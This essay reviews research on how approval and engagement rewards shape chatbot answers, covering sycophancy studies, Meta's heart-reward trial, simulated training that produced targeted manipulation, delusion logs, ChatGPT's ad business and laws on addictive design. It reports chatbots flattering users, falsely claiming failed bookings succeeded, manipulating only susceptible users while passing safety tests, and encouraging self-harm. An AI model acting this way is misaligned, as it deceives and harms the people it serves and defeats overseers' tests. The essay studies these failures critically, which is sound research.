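Nearly everything in the table comes from the companies themselves, apart from the press interviews about ChatGPT. Meta's employees wrote its two papers and had reason to present their methods as successful. Their admissions are more persuasive, since a company gains little from reporting that version 12 failed or that its target isn't welfare. The accounts of OpenAI's employees can't be checked against its internal figures, but the company's statement confirms that it went ahead despite testers' doubts.

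Outsiders can also study how a chatbot behaves, for example by counting how often it flatters people or ends an answer by inviting them to continue. But the same behaviour can have different causes. A chatbot might offer to explain more because annotators found such offers helpful, because its developer rewarded further messages, or because the developer kept whichever version people returned to. To tell these causes apart, outsiders would need the reward signals, their weights, and the results that decided each release.

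It would also help to know what a company does when those results conflict. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as sycophancy, even when A/B tests look good. Outsiders can't tell how often it has held back a version that people liked and used more.

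## What do engagement and approval signals do to a chatbot's answers?

To show that rewarding a chatbot for approval or engagement harms people, researchers have to establish both that the reward changes the chatbot's answers and that the changed answers leave people worse off. Experiments have demonstrated parts of each effect, but seldom both effects for the same behaviour. The evidence is strongest for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

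### Why approval can reward agreement

Sycophancy can develop without anyone wanting it. Suppose raters see two possible answers and prefer the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. For a reward model to predict this, it has to score the agreeing answer about 0.2 points higher, because $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. Reinforcement learning can greatly magnify that small lead. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has strength $\beta$, ideal training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by

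$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of agreement become about 7.4 times as high. A chatbot that used to agree half the time would now agree 88% of the time, even though the raters only slightly preferred agreement.

These numbers are invented, but researchers suspected early on that something similar was happening. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) credit Sharma and colleagues (2023), among others, with showing that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, and with finding some evidence that training on human feedback contributes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues add that it remains unclear how much of this sycophancy comes from that training and how much from the text the models learned from beforehand.

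Meta has since tested an approval signal on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of the Meta AI assistant would give a reply a heart (a "Love" reaction). They added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, then randomly assigned users to different versions of the assistant. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight. Its tone also became more "positive and bubbly", and its pre-release scores for helpfulness and safety were lower.

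This is causal evidence that rewarding approval changes a chatbot's answers. It does not prove that the reward increases sycophancy, because a cheerful reply can still disagree with the user. The training also produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often send a heart when ending a conversation. A reward for further messages would be unlikely to encourage goodbyes, so rewarding approval and rewarding engagement can have opposite effects on a chatbot's answers.

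### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) used three sets of material and reported that eleven chatbot models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

| Material | Chatbots affirmed the user | People affirmed the user |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | about 87% | 39% |
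| 2,000 Reddit posts about a conflict in which readers had judged the author to be in the wrong | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature | 47% | no figure |

The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points, since it is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47. For the advice requests, the chatbots affirmed users more than twice as often as people did. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the least affirming model was 38 points above the human rate of 39% and the most affirming was 55 points above.

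The Reddit result is weaker than it looks. People sided with the poster zero percent of the time because the researchers selected only posts where readers had condemned the poster. Cheng and colleagues explain in the study's 2025 preprint, also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, that they told the models to answer these posts with only one of two verdicts, so a model choosing at random would have sided with the poster half the time. Separating flattery from poor judgment would also require posts where readers had supported the poster, to see whether the models wrongly condemned those posters as often as they wrongly supported the others.

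The advice requests are better evidence because the models could answer freely. But the percentages count only replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected what the user had done, and the median model gave such replies to 885 of the 3,027 requests. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the other replies in various ways. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than most people.

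### What does agreement do to people?

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans measured the effects on users. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had blamed for a conflict but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either took their side or explained why they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which Cheng and colleagues had instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

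The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
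| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

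The experiments are strong causal evidence about what people believe and intend just after a conversation. They don't show whether anyone with a real conflict later apologised, or whether people went back to the flattering chatbot. Because the researchers instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, the experiments can't show that training on users' ratings would produce sycophancy. They do show why it might, since people gave higher ratings to the version that made them less willing to put things right.

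Some participants praised the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair, and about as many praised the critical one in the same way. So a user who wants an outside opinion may not notice that the chatbot is only repeating their own.

### Harmful compared with what?

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin calls these experiments well designed but disputes the conclusions people draw from them. He argues that whether a chatbot harms someone depends on what that person would have done otherwise. Few people would have consulted an AI instructed to condemn them, and many would have talked to a spouse or a friend, who might flatter them just as much.

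In the experiment on real conflicts, people rated how right they had been at about 5.2 on average after talking to the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 after talking to the critical one. The experiment didn't measure how people would have rated themselves without talking to anyone, so the difference could be due entirely to the flattery, entirely to the criticism, or to both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral comparison and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

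In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI, although the text was the same. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the flattery changed their judgments by about the same amount in both cases. This supports Tappin's point, since a flattering friend could do as much damage as a flattering chatbot. It also means that replacing a frank friend with a flattering chatbot would be a loss. Every human baseline in these studies came from strangers, so none of them measured how frank friends are.

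Tappin gives an example from loneliness research where the conclusion depended on the comparison. Participants spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the two groups that had a conversation and did not fall in the other two. The chatbot was therefore more helpful than YouTube but no more helpful than a stranger.

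His objection is a good reason not to say that sycophantic chatbots have made society worse at settling quarrels. It is weaker against the claim about incentives, because a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs to know how they compare. But the experiments used an extreme alternative, an adviser that always finds its users morally unacceptable, which no company would release. People may like a tactful, honest chatbot nearly as much as a flattering one. If so, a company would lose little by making its product less sycophantic. An experiment could settle both questions by adding a balanced chatbot and a conversation with a friend of the participant's choice.

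### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

Most people might dislike flattery, or at least rate it poorly when the stakes are high. Williams and colleagues tested whether that would be enough to prevent harmful behaviour. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, simulated users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about urges such as taking drugs. The original model gave sensible advice, but when all the users rewarded encouragement of these urges, training soon produced a chatbot that encouraged them. The researchers then had only 2% of the users reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The trained chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in that 2% and still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

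A simple calculation shows why training favours this. Say that each user gives a score of +1 to a reply they like and −1 to one they dislike:

- good advice for everyone: 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96
- encouragement for everyone: 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96
- encouragement for the susceptible 2% only: 0.98 + 0.02 = 1.00

The last policy does best, provided the chatbot can recognise who is susceptible. In the simulation, it could do so from a description of the user, which often implied that the person was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without such an explicit description. Real users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, whereas a chatbot normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer. Ratings from users therefore allow targeting that ratings from paid raters usually don't.

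In another setting, a booking assistant's booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, and after training the assistant often claimed that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter reduced harmful behaviour in some other settings, but no version of it worked best in every setting.

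The simulation gives causal evidence about the training method, but none of its users were real. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. In that setting, acting on harmful advice led users to rate the chatbot more highly. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly, but all of them are small and old by current standards. The results show that training on users' ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not that it has done so in any chatbot on the market.

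### Questions that teach and questions that prolong

If a developer rewards a chatbot for prompting further messages, the last line of an answer may be the easiest part to change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in ChatGPT, such as "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". Less than two weeks earlier, another update to the same model had reduced "unnecessary dead ends" in response to user feedback. OpenAI does not say whether the earlier update caused the teaser phrasing.

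This evidence is anecdotal. It confirms that ChatGPT used teasers often enough for OpenAI to act, but OpenAI does not say how often they appeared or why. Training for engagement is a plausible cause, especially since Meta has used predictions of whether a user will write again to help select training examples for its social characters. Another possible cause is that raters found offers of more help polite.

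Researchers have more systematically studied companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oguz-Uguralp and Kaan-Uguralp collected 1,200 chatbot replies to goodbye messages, 200 from each of six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. A language model played the user, chatted until the app had replied four times, and then said something like "I think I'll log off now".

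The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six categories. Some replies implied that the user's leaving would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user with questions, and others carried on as if nobody had said goodbye. The apps were responding to a simulated user, so their replies don't show how people would have reacted. They also don't show why the apps replied this way. The companies may have rewarded longer conversations, or the models may have learned dramatic farewells from fiction.

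A closing question is not always a trick. Suppose a chatbot has just explained to a student why a bond's price falls when interest rates rise. It could end in several ways:

- "If rates fell to 4%, would your bond be worth more or less than $1,000?"
- "Are you planning to sell the bond, or keep it until it pays out?"
- "Want to know the one mistake that ruins most bond investors?"

The three questions serve different purposes, but a count of messages would treat them alike. The student has to apply the explanation to answer the question about a fall to 4%, and the chatbot can use her answer to decide whether to explain again. The question about selling helps the chatbot give relevant advice. The last question requires only curiosity from her, and the chatbot asks it while withholding something it could already have told her.

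Wording is an unreliable guide too. OpenAI also lists "If you want…" as an example of teaser-style phrasing, but a tutor could use the same words to offer a practice problem. A better guide is what the user has to do next, and whether the chatbot's reply depends on how well they do it. Users may not learn much from even a good question if the chatbot then supplies the answer regardless, as it did in the three-country trial of fact-checking conversations. A developer could test whether closing questions help people learn by removing them for a random half of learners and giving everyone an unaided test a week later.

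### Romance and delusion in long conversations

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who developed delusions while using chatbots. Some believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or awakened a conscious machine, and one died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots wrote. A language model then applied the codes to every message. On a sample of 560 judgments, its coding matched the human majority's 78% of the time.

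More than 70% of the chatbots' messages met the researchers' definition of sycophancy. This definition is broad, since it includes summarising what the user has just said, which good teachers and therapists also do. A narrower and more informative code covers messages that attribute great significance to the user or the user's ideas, and it applied to 37.5% of the chatbots' messages.

At least 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. After a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Romantic messages from either side also predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long.

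Moore and colleagues' calculation shows that romantic messages appeared in longer conversations, but not that romance kept people talking. It compares messages at the same relative position in their conversations. A message halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100 messages after it, compared with 50 for one halfway through a 100-message conversation, but it also has twice as many messages before it. Moore and colleagues recognise that romance may have prolonged the conversations, or may have developed because people had already been talking for so long.

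The sample is also highly selected. Participants had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, many came from a support group, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. So the study can't show how common such cases are, or whether chatbots flatter people who become deluded more than they flatter others. Four-fifths of the conversations were with GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update OpenAI withdrew, but the logs don't show which version or training signal produced a particular reply.

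The evidence that engagement or approval signals cause such spirals is therefore correlational at best. Meta's experiment with hearts suggests one way they could. Han and colleagues observed that users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, and that the hearts tended to cluster in a few kinds of conversation, including ones where people bonded with the AI. A chatbot trained on hearts would learn disproportionately from those users. Nobody has tested whether this makes it more likely to encourage romance or delusions.

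The logs do show chatbots failing users who were in danger, whatever the cause. In response to 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in only 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

### What has reduced sycophancy?

There is little public evidence on whether newer models are less sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues included OpenAI's GPT-5 among the eleven models they tested. GPT-5 also accounted for 12% of the conversations in the delusion study. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy there, but had too little data to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. ChatGPT no longer offers either model.

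OpenAI has also changed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Since October 2025, the spec has covered signs of delusion and mania, and discouraged language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. An August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false premises. These changes describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI's release notes include no sycophancy scores to show whether its models follow them.

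In the experiment on real conflicts, a few sentences of instructions were enough to make the same model approve or condemn people's behaviour. The difficulty is writing instructions that make a chatbot honest without making it hostile. Changing the tone is unlikely to help, because a flattering reply influenced people's judgments just as much in a neutral, machine-like tone as in a warm one. Telling people that the adviser was an AI did not protect them either.

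Safety training can improve a chatbot's test results more than its behaviour. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into their training data, where they made up as much as three-quarters of the total in some runs. The therapy chatbot remained almost as harmful but scored better on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of the users it was trained on were susceptible, it scored no differently from the original model, even without the safety examples. Tests are unlikely to detect the harmful behaviour unless they include conversations with people who seem dependent on the chatbot.

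A developer can also give users' approval less weight. Han and colleagues tested a version of Meta's assistant that put a third as much weight on hearts as their other version did. It received 9.7% more hearts than a version that gave them no weight, while the other version received 28% more. Its helpfulness score fell less than the other version's, but its safety score fell by a similar amount.

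## Which business and legal pressures favour engagement, and which favour understanding?

A developer that gives less weight to hearts or return visits may end up with a product people use less. How much that costs the company depends on how it makes money.

### What an extra message is worth

In an invented example, every message costs a company 1 cent in computing. One customer pays a flat $20 a month. Another pays nothing but sees ads that earn the company an average of 2 cents a message. The third is a business that pays 3 cents a message. The table shows what the company has left each month after computing costs.

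| How the company earns money | 300 messages | 600 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription of $20 | $17 | $14 |
| Advertising at 2 cents a message | $3 | $6 |
| Metered use at 3 cents a message | $6 | $12 |

Advertising rewards a company for every extra message, while a flat subscription fee rewards brevity, because the company earns most from a subscriber who gets what she needs quickly and then renews. Brevity only sometimes helps people understand. For example, a subscription business should prefer an assistant that explains bond prices to a student in two exchanges over one that takes six, even when the extra exchanges come from asking her to calculate the price herself.

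Longer use can also pay for itself under a subscription if it makes people more likely to renew. A subscriber with a 90% chance of renewing each month stays for ten months on average, so at 300 messages a month the company earns $170 from her in total. If a change to the chatbot doubles her messages and raises the chance of renewal to 95%, she stays for 20 months on average and the company earns $280. Even with twice the messages, the company would earn more than it did before the change at any renewal rate above about 92%.

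A subscriber might renew because the chatbot has become more useful, but the company earns the same money if she renews out of habit or because the chatbot flatters her. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people said they were more likely to return to a flattering adviser, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of overuse, users keep returning to a product that barely benefits them.

Most chatbot users don't subscribe. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put ChatGPT's paying customers at about 100 million, or 8.5% of its weekly users. That is roughly eleven free users for every paying one. If each free user in the example sends 100 messages a month, the eleven together cost $11, which is most of the $17 from the subscriber. The company can recover that money by persuading some free users to subscribe, which gives it a reason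 to make the free version habit-forming and its limits noticeable. With ads at 2 cents a message, the same eleven users would bring in a surplus of $11.

A provider that charges by usage also earns more from extra messages, but the customer sees the bill and has a reason to stop paying for messages that don't help. This check is weaker when an employee sends the messages and someone else pays for them.

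### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began showing ads to American users on 9 February 2026. By 21 October it had extended them to 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, but not on the more expensive subscriptions or on business and education accounts. OpenAI does not show ads to users it identifies as under 18, or next to conversations about health or politics. Free users can also turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages and fewer features. The invented example would lead us to expect this trade-off, because a free user who sees no ads costs money to serve and brings in no revenue.

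ChatGPT shows labelled ads below its answers. OpenAI's software chooses each ad based on the current conversation, the advertiser's bid and the ad's likely relevance. If users have personalisation switched on, the software can also use their past chats and information ChatGPT has stored about them. OpenAI does not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

When ChatGPT's ads launched, advertisers paid $60 for every thousand times an ad appeared, and by April the price had fallen to as little as $25, PPC Land reported. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or bid for a result such as a sale, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). To measure results, they can install software that sends OpenAI data on what visitors do on their websites after clicking. In November OpenAI added estimates of how many people saw a campaign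 and how often each person saw it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More*.

Advertising rewards longer conversations only when the ads earn more than the extra messages cost. At $25 per thousand, each ad earns 2.5 cents. New Street Research, whose forecast appears in Digiday's *In graphic detail*, assumes that 20% of chats carry ads this year. If one answer in five carried an ad at that price, the company would earn an average of half a cent a message. That is less than the example's invented cost of 1 cent, so the company would lose money, on average, on every extra message.

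When advertisers pay by the click or the sale, that also changes which conversations make money. A question about which broker to use may lead to a click, while ten more messages about why bond prices move may earn nothing. This kind of advertising favours conversations that end in a purchase, and a chatbot could respond by steering a student away from the explanation and towards buying something.

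OpenAI's ad revenue is still small. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a reprint of a December 2026 Wall Street Journal article, gives OpenAI's own figure of $3 billion a year from ads at the current rate, out of about $50 billion in total revenue. That is $2.50 a year for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. But Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported a goal of $100 billion by 2030, or about $83 per user if the number of users stayed the same. To reach that goal, OpenAI would have to show many more ads, charge much more for them, or attract many more users.

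Charging more will be hard unless the ads work better. In a working paper cited by Digiday, Kaiser and Schulze found that a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought American online shops $0.89 in sales, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. New Street had assumed that advertisers pay around $5 a click, which shops couldn't sustain on $0.89 in sales per visit, and now thinks this estimate may be too high.

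### Do the ads change the answers?

Before launching ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that they would not influence answers. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Its help page says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape or rank the model's responses.

The first promise rules out recommending a product because someone paid for it. The second covers time spent, but not other measures of engagement such as messages, return visits or clicks. OpenAI could keep both promises and still release whichever version of ChatGPT brings people back most often. Former and current employees say it chose a version this way in April 2025, before it had any ads.

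A company's priorities can also change. In January OpenAI wrote that it put user trust and experience ahead of revenue. In December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that "our most important business metric will be top-line revenue", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. The two statements are compatible, since a company can limit how it earns money and still judge its business by revenue. The memo made revenue the main measure in place of weekly active users, which slightly weakens the incentive to increase use for its own sake.

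There is little public evidence on whether ads have changed ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. Trust is also a poor test of whether answers have changed, because users can't see the answer they would have received without ads. None of OpenAI's announcements compares answers given with and without ads.

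Outsiders could attempt that comparison by sending the same questions from free accounts with ads on and off and looking for differences in the products mentioned, the length of the answers and the number of closing offers. This would detect an effect of the ads on individual answers but miss a slower one, in which OpenAI trains or selects a model that suits its advertising business and gives the same model to everyone, including subscribers. To detect that, researchers would have to follow successive versions of the model and find out why OpenAI chose them.

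Some new formats make the separation harder to define. Businesses can now pay to promote a "Business Agent", a chatbot that answers questions about their products inside ChatGPT. A user who opens one has chosen to talk to the seller, and OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's own answers offers little protection there.

### Anthropic's refusal and Meta's feeds

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rejects all advertising in the company's chatbot, Claude. Its main argument is that even ads shown separately from the answers would give Anthropic a reason to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation might be short. It also argues that such incentives tend to grow once a company builds them into its revenue targets.

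The argument is sound but limited, and it comes from a competitor that sells something else. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* reports that metered use, which also brings in more money as use rises, accounted for $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of this use is software working on coding jobs rather than people chatting, so the greater risk may be that customers hand over work they would have learned from, rather than that they talk for too long.

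Anthropic's refusal to sell ads may not be permanent. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the filing shows no plan to sell them, but the company has said it would explain its reasons if it ever needed to revisit the decision. Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas* compares Anthropic with Netflix, which resisted advertising for years and introduced it after losing subscribers in 2022. It also quotes the filing's warning that free users "may never convert to paid plans".

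Meta can earn advertising money from a chat without placing an ad in it. Since December 2025 it has used conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram, though not at first in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see hiking groups and ads for boots. A message that reveals an interest is therefore valuable to Meta even if the assistant answers it badly. Meta says it does not use conversations about topics such as religion, health or political views to choose ads.

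### Competition for users, and buyers who can ask for proof

Competition could favour either engagement or understanding. If people can switch easily, they will probably leave a company that wastes their time, but they may also leave one that sends them away after one good answer if a rival is more fun to talk to.

In February 2026, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked ads in chatbots. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February. This suggests that some people care whether a chatbot carries ads, but any product shown during the Super Bowl gets attention, and ChatGPT's free users have mostly stayed. In the same article, Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetisation, ranks user trust first, value to users second and value to advertisers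 third, and expects the third to follow from the other two.

Schools can demand evidence of learning more easily than individual users can, because they already give tests, can compare classes, and buy for hundreds of pupils at once. The trial in Sierra Leone shows that a large developer will take part in such a comparison. American law gives some schools a reason to ask for one. The Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on school funding, sorts programmes into tiers by the quality of their evidence, with those backed by a well-designed randomised experiment at the top. Schools that receive federal money for improving poor results must spend it on programmes in the top three tiers.

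However, the third tier accepts a correlation with statistical controls, and the outcome doesn't have to be a test that pupils take without the software. A supplier could qualify by showing that pupils who used its product more got better marks, although keen pupils may be more likely to do both. A school that wants to pay for understanding could require an unaided test in the contract and withhold part of the fee until pupils have taken it.

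Employers' incentives are more mixed. A firm that buys a chatbot to produce code usually cares about the code, and may not mind if its programmers learn nothing about Trio, the library in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. It has more reason to care about their learning if they must later check the chatbot's work. A firm that buys training can demand the same kind of test that a school can.

### Laws on addictive design

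Until recently, few laws restricted designs that keep people using a product. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks from their design, including risks to users' mental well-being. It also requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not profile the user. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

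The Commission's first completed case under the Act concerned TikTok Lite's reward scheme, which gave people points for watching and liking videos. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU, and in August 2024 the Commission made the withdrawal binding. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's main app breaks the law through infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised recommender. It suggested effective screen-time breaks and changes to the recommender. The preliminary finding does not oblige TikTok to change anything, and the company can contest it.

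In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam enforced the requirement to offer an unprofiled feed. It ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose such a feed on Facebook and Instagram and to stop the apps from switching them back. Meta said it would appeal.

American states have concentrated on children and on companion chatbots. The table gives the main requirements of four laws in California and New York.

| Law | What it requires | When it applies |
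|---|---|---|
| California SB 976 | A parent's consent before a platform gives a child a feed based on the child's data | Already covers users a platform knows are children; platforms must check ages from 1 January 2027 |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | A parent's consent for similar feeds, and for notifications about them between midnight and 6 a.m. | 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules, which her office proposed in September 2025 |
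| California SB 243 | A plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, and a reminder to known children every three hours to take a break | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's AI companion law | A similar plan, and a reminder every three hours that the companion is not human | Since 5 November 2025 |

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged SB 976 as a restriction on free speech. In September 2025 a federal appeals court rejected most of the challenge but blocked a rule about hiding the number of likes.

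The feed laws would probably reduce use. In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, a chronological feed reduced use but did not increase participants' knowledge of politics. The participants were adults, and children may respond differently.

The chatbot laws interfere less with engagement. A reminder every three hours will not reach someone who has six half-hour conversations. An early draft of California's SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed this restriction before the bill passed. The law therefore leaves companies free to train a companion to prolong conversations, as long as they meet its safety and disclosure rules.

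Lawsuits may put more pressure on companies than these statutes do. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms, in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. Both companies said they would appeal. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but thousands of similar claims are pending, which gives companies a financial reason to reconsider features such as autoplay.

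The law on chatbots is less developed. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit over a 14-year-old user's suicide to proceed against the companion app Character.AI. She declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the app's design was to blame.

These rules and lawsuits make some ways of holding people's attention more expensive. A company could comply by adding breaks, turning off autoplay and offering a chronological feed, and never check whether its users understand anything better. Regulators can't check for understanding just by opening the app, as they can for endless scrolling.

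## Can a system be optimised for understanding?

A company that wants to optimise for understanding has to turn it into a number, as X does with predicted replies. It has to choose an outcome, measure it in learners, work out which answers produced it, and train on the result, and each of these steps is harder than it is with clicks.

### Choosing an outcome

The company could measure delayed recall, such as what a student remembers about bonds after a week, or transfer, such as whether she can price a kind of bond she hasn't seen before. It could also measure how well calibrated her confidence is, such as whether she is right about 80% of the time when she says she is 80% sure.

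Measuring calibration takes one extra question. The student states the probability $c$ that her answer is right, and the software records $o$ as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Her penalty is

$$(c - o)^2$$

A student's penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 if she was 90% sure of it, but 0.36 if she was 60% sure. Training a tutor to reduce this penalty would therefore discourage it from leaving her overconfident. Calibration would be a poor target on its own, though, because a student who expects to get everything wrong, and does, receives no penalty.

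A tutor can look better or worse depending on which outcome is measured. In the UK trial of LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching, pupils received help after getting a mathematics question wrong. The table shows how often they then succeeded, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*.

| Type of help | Same question, second attempt | First question on the next topic |
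|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Human tutors beat hints by almost 26 percentage points on the repeated question and by 4.5 points on the next topic. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic may have been due to chance, since its 95% credible interval ran from −1.4 to +12.4 points.

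### Collecting results and tracing them to answers

Suppose a company invites 1,000 users of its assistant to take a short test a week after a conversation. Only 300 take it, and 210 of them pass. The pass rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 21% to 91%, depending on how many of the other 700 would have passed. If the company instead tested people when they next opened the app, a version that drove away struggling learners would appear to teach better. Paying a random sample of users to take the test would reduce the problem, but it would add an expense that recording clicks doesn't.

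A student who passes may also have learned from her textbook or her teacher. To isolate the assistant's contribution, the company can compare average scores in an A/B test. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations takes about $16/d^2$ people in each group. A difference of 0.2 requires 400 people per group. A difference of 0.05, more typical of a small change to a product, requires 6,400. If only 30% of those invited take the test, the company has to invite nearly 43,000 people to fill both groups.

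That would settle one comparison between two versions, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every conversation. A company could train a model to predict delayed test results from conversations and use its predictions as the reward. But the chatbot might then learn to exploit the model's errors, as happened with version 12 of Meta's social characters.

The company may also have replaced the chatbot by the time the results of a delayed test arrive. An immediate test would be faster but could favour the wrong method, as it would have in the comparison of rereading with self-testing.

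Privacy limits the data too. Matching a test to an earlier conversation means keeping some link between the two for weeks, and many learners are children. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) studied 500 student conversations with AI in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, but could not release 400 of them because of ethics and privacy restrictions.

### A recommender for memory

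Software that schedules flashcards avoids much of this difficulty, because each practice question also tests what the learner remembers from last time. Settles and Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, describe how the language app Duolingo used this information to decide which words people should practise. Their method, half-life regression, assumes that the probability $p$ of recalling a word falls with time:

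$$p = 2^{-\Delta/h}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the time since the learner last practised the word, and $h$ is the word's half-life in her memory. If the half-life is four days, she has a 71% chance of recalling the word after two days, 50% after four and 25% after eight.

An older flashcard method, the Leitner system, in effect doubles a word's half-life in memory after each correct answer and halves it after each mistake. Duolingo's software instead estimated these adjustments from learners' records, then had learners practise the words they were most likely to have forgotten. This is a recommender system like a social media feed, but it ranks items by predicted recall instead of predicted replies.

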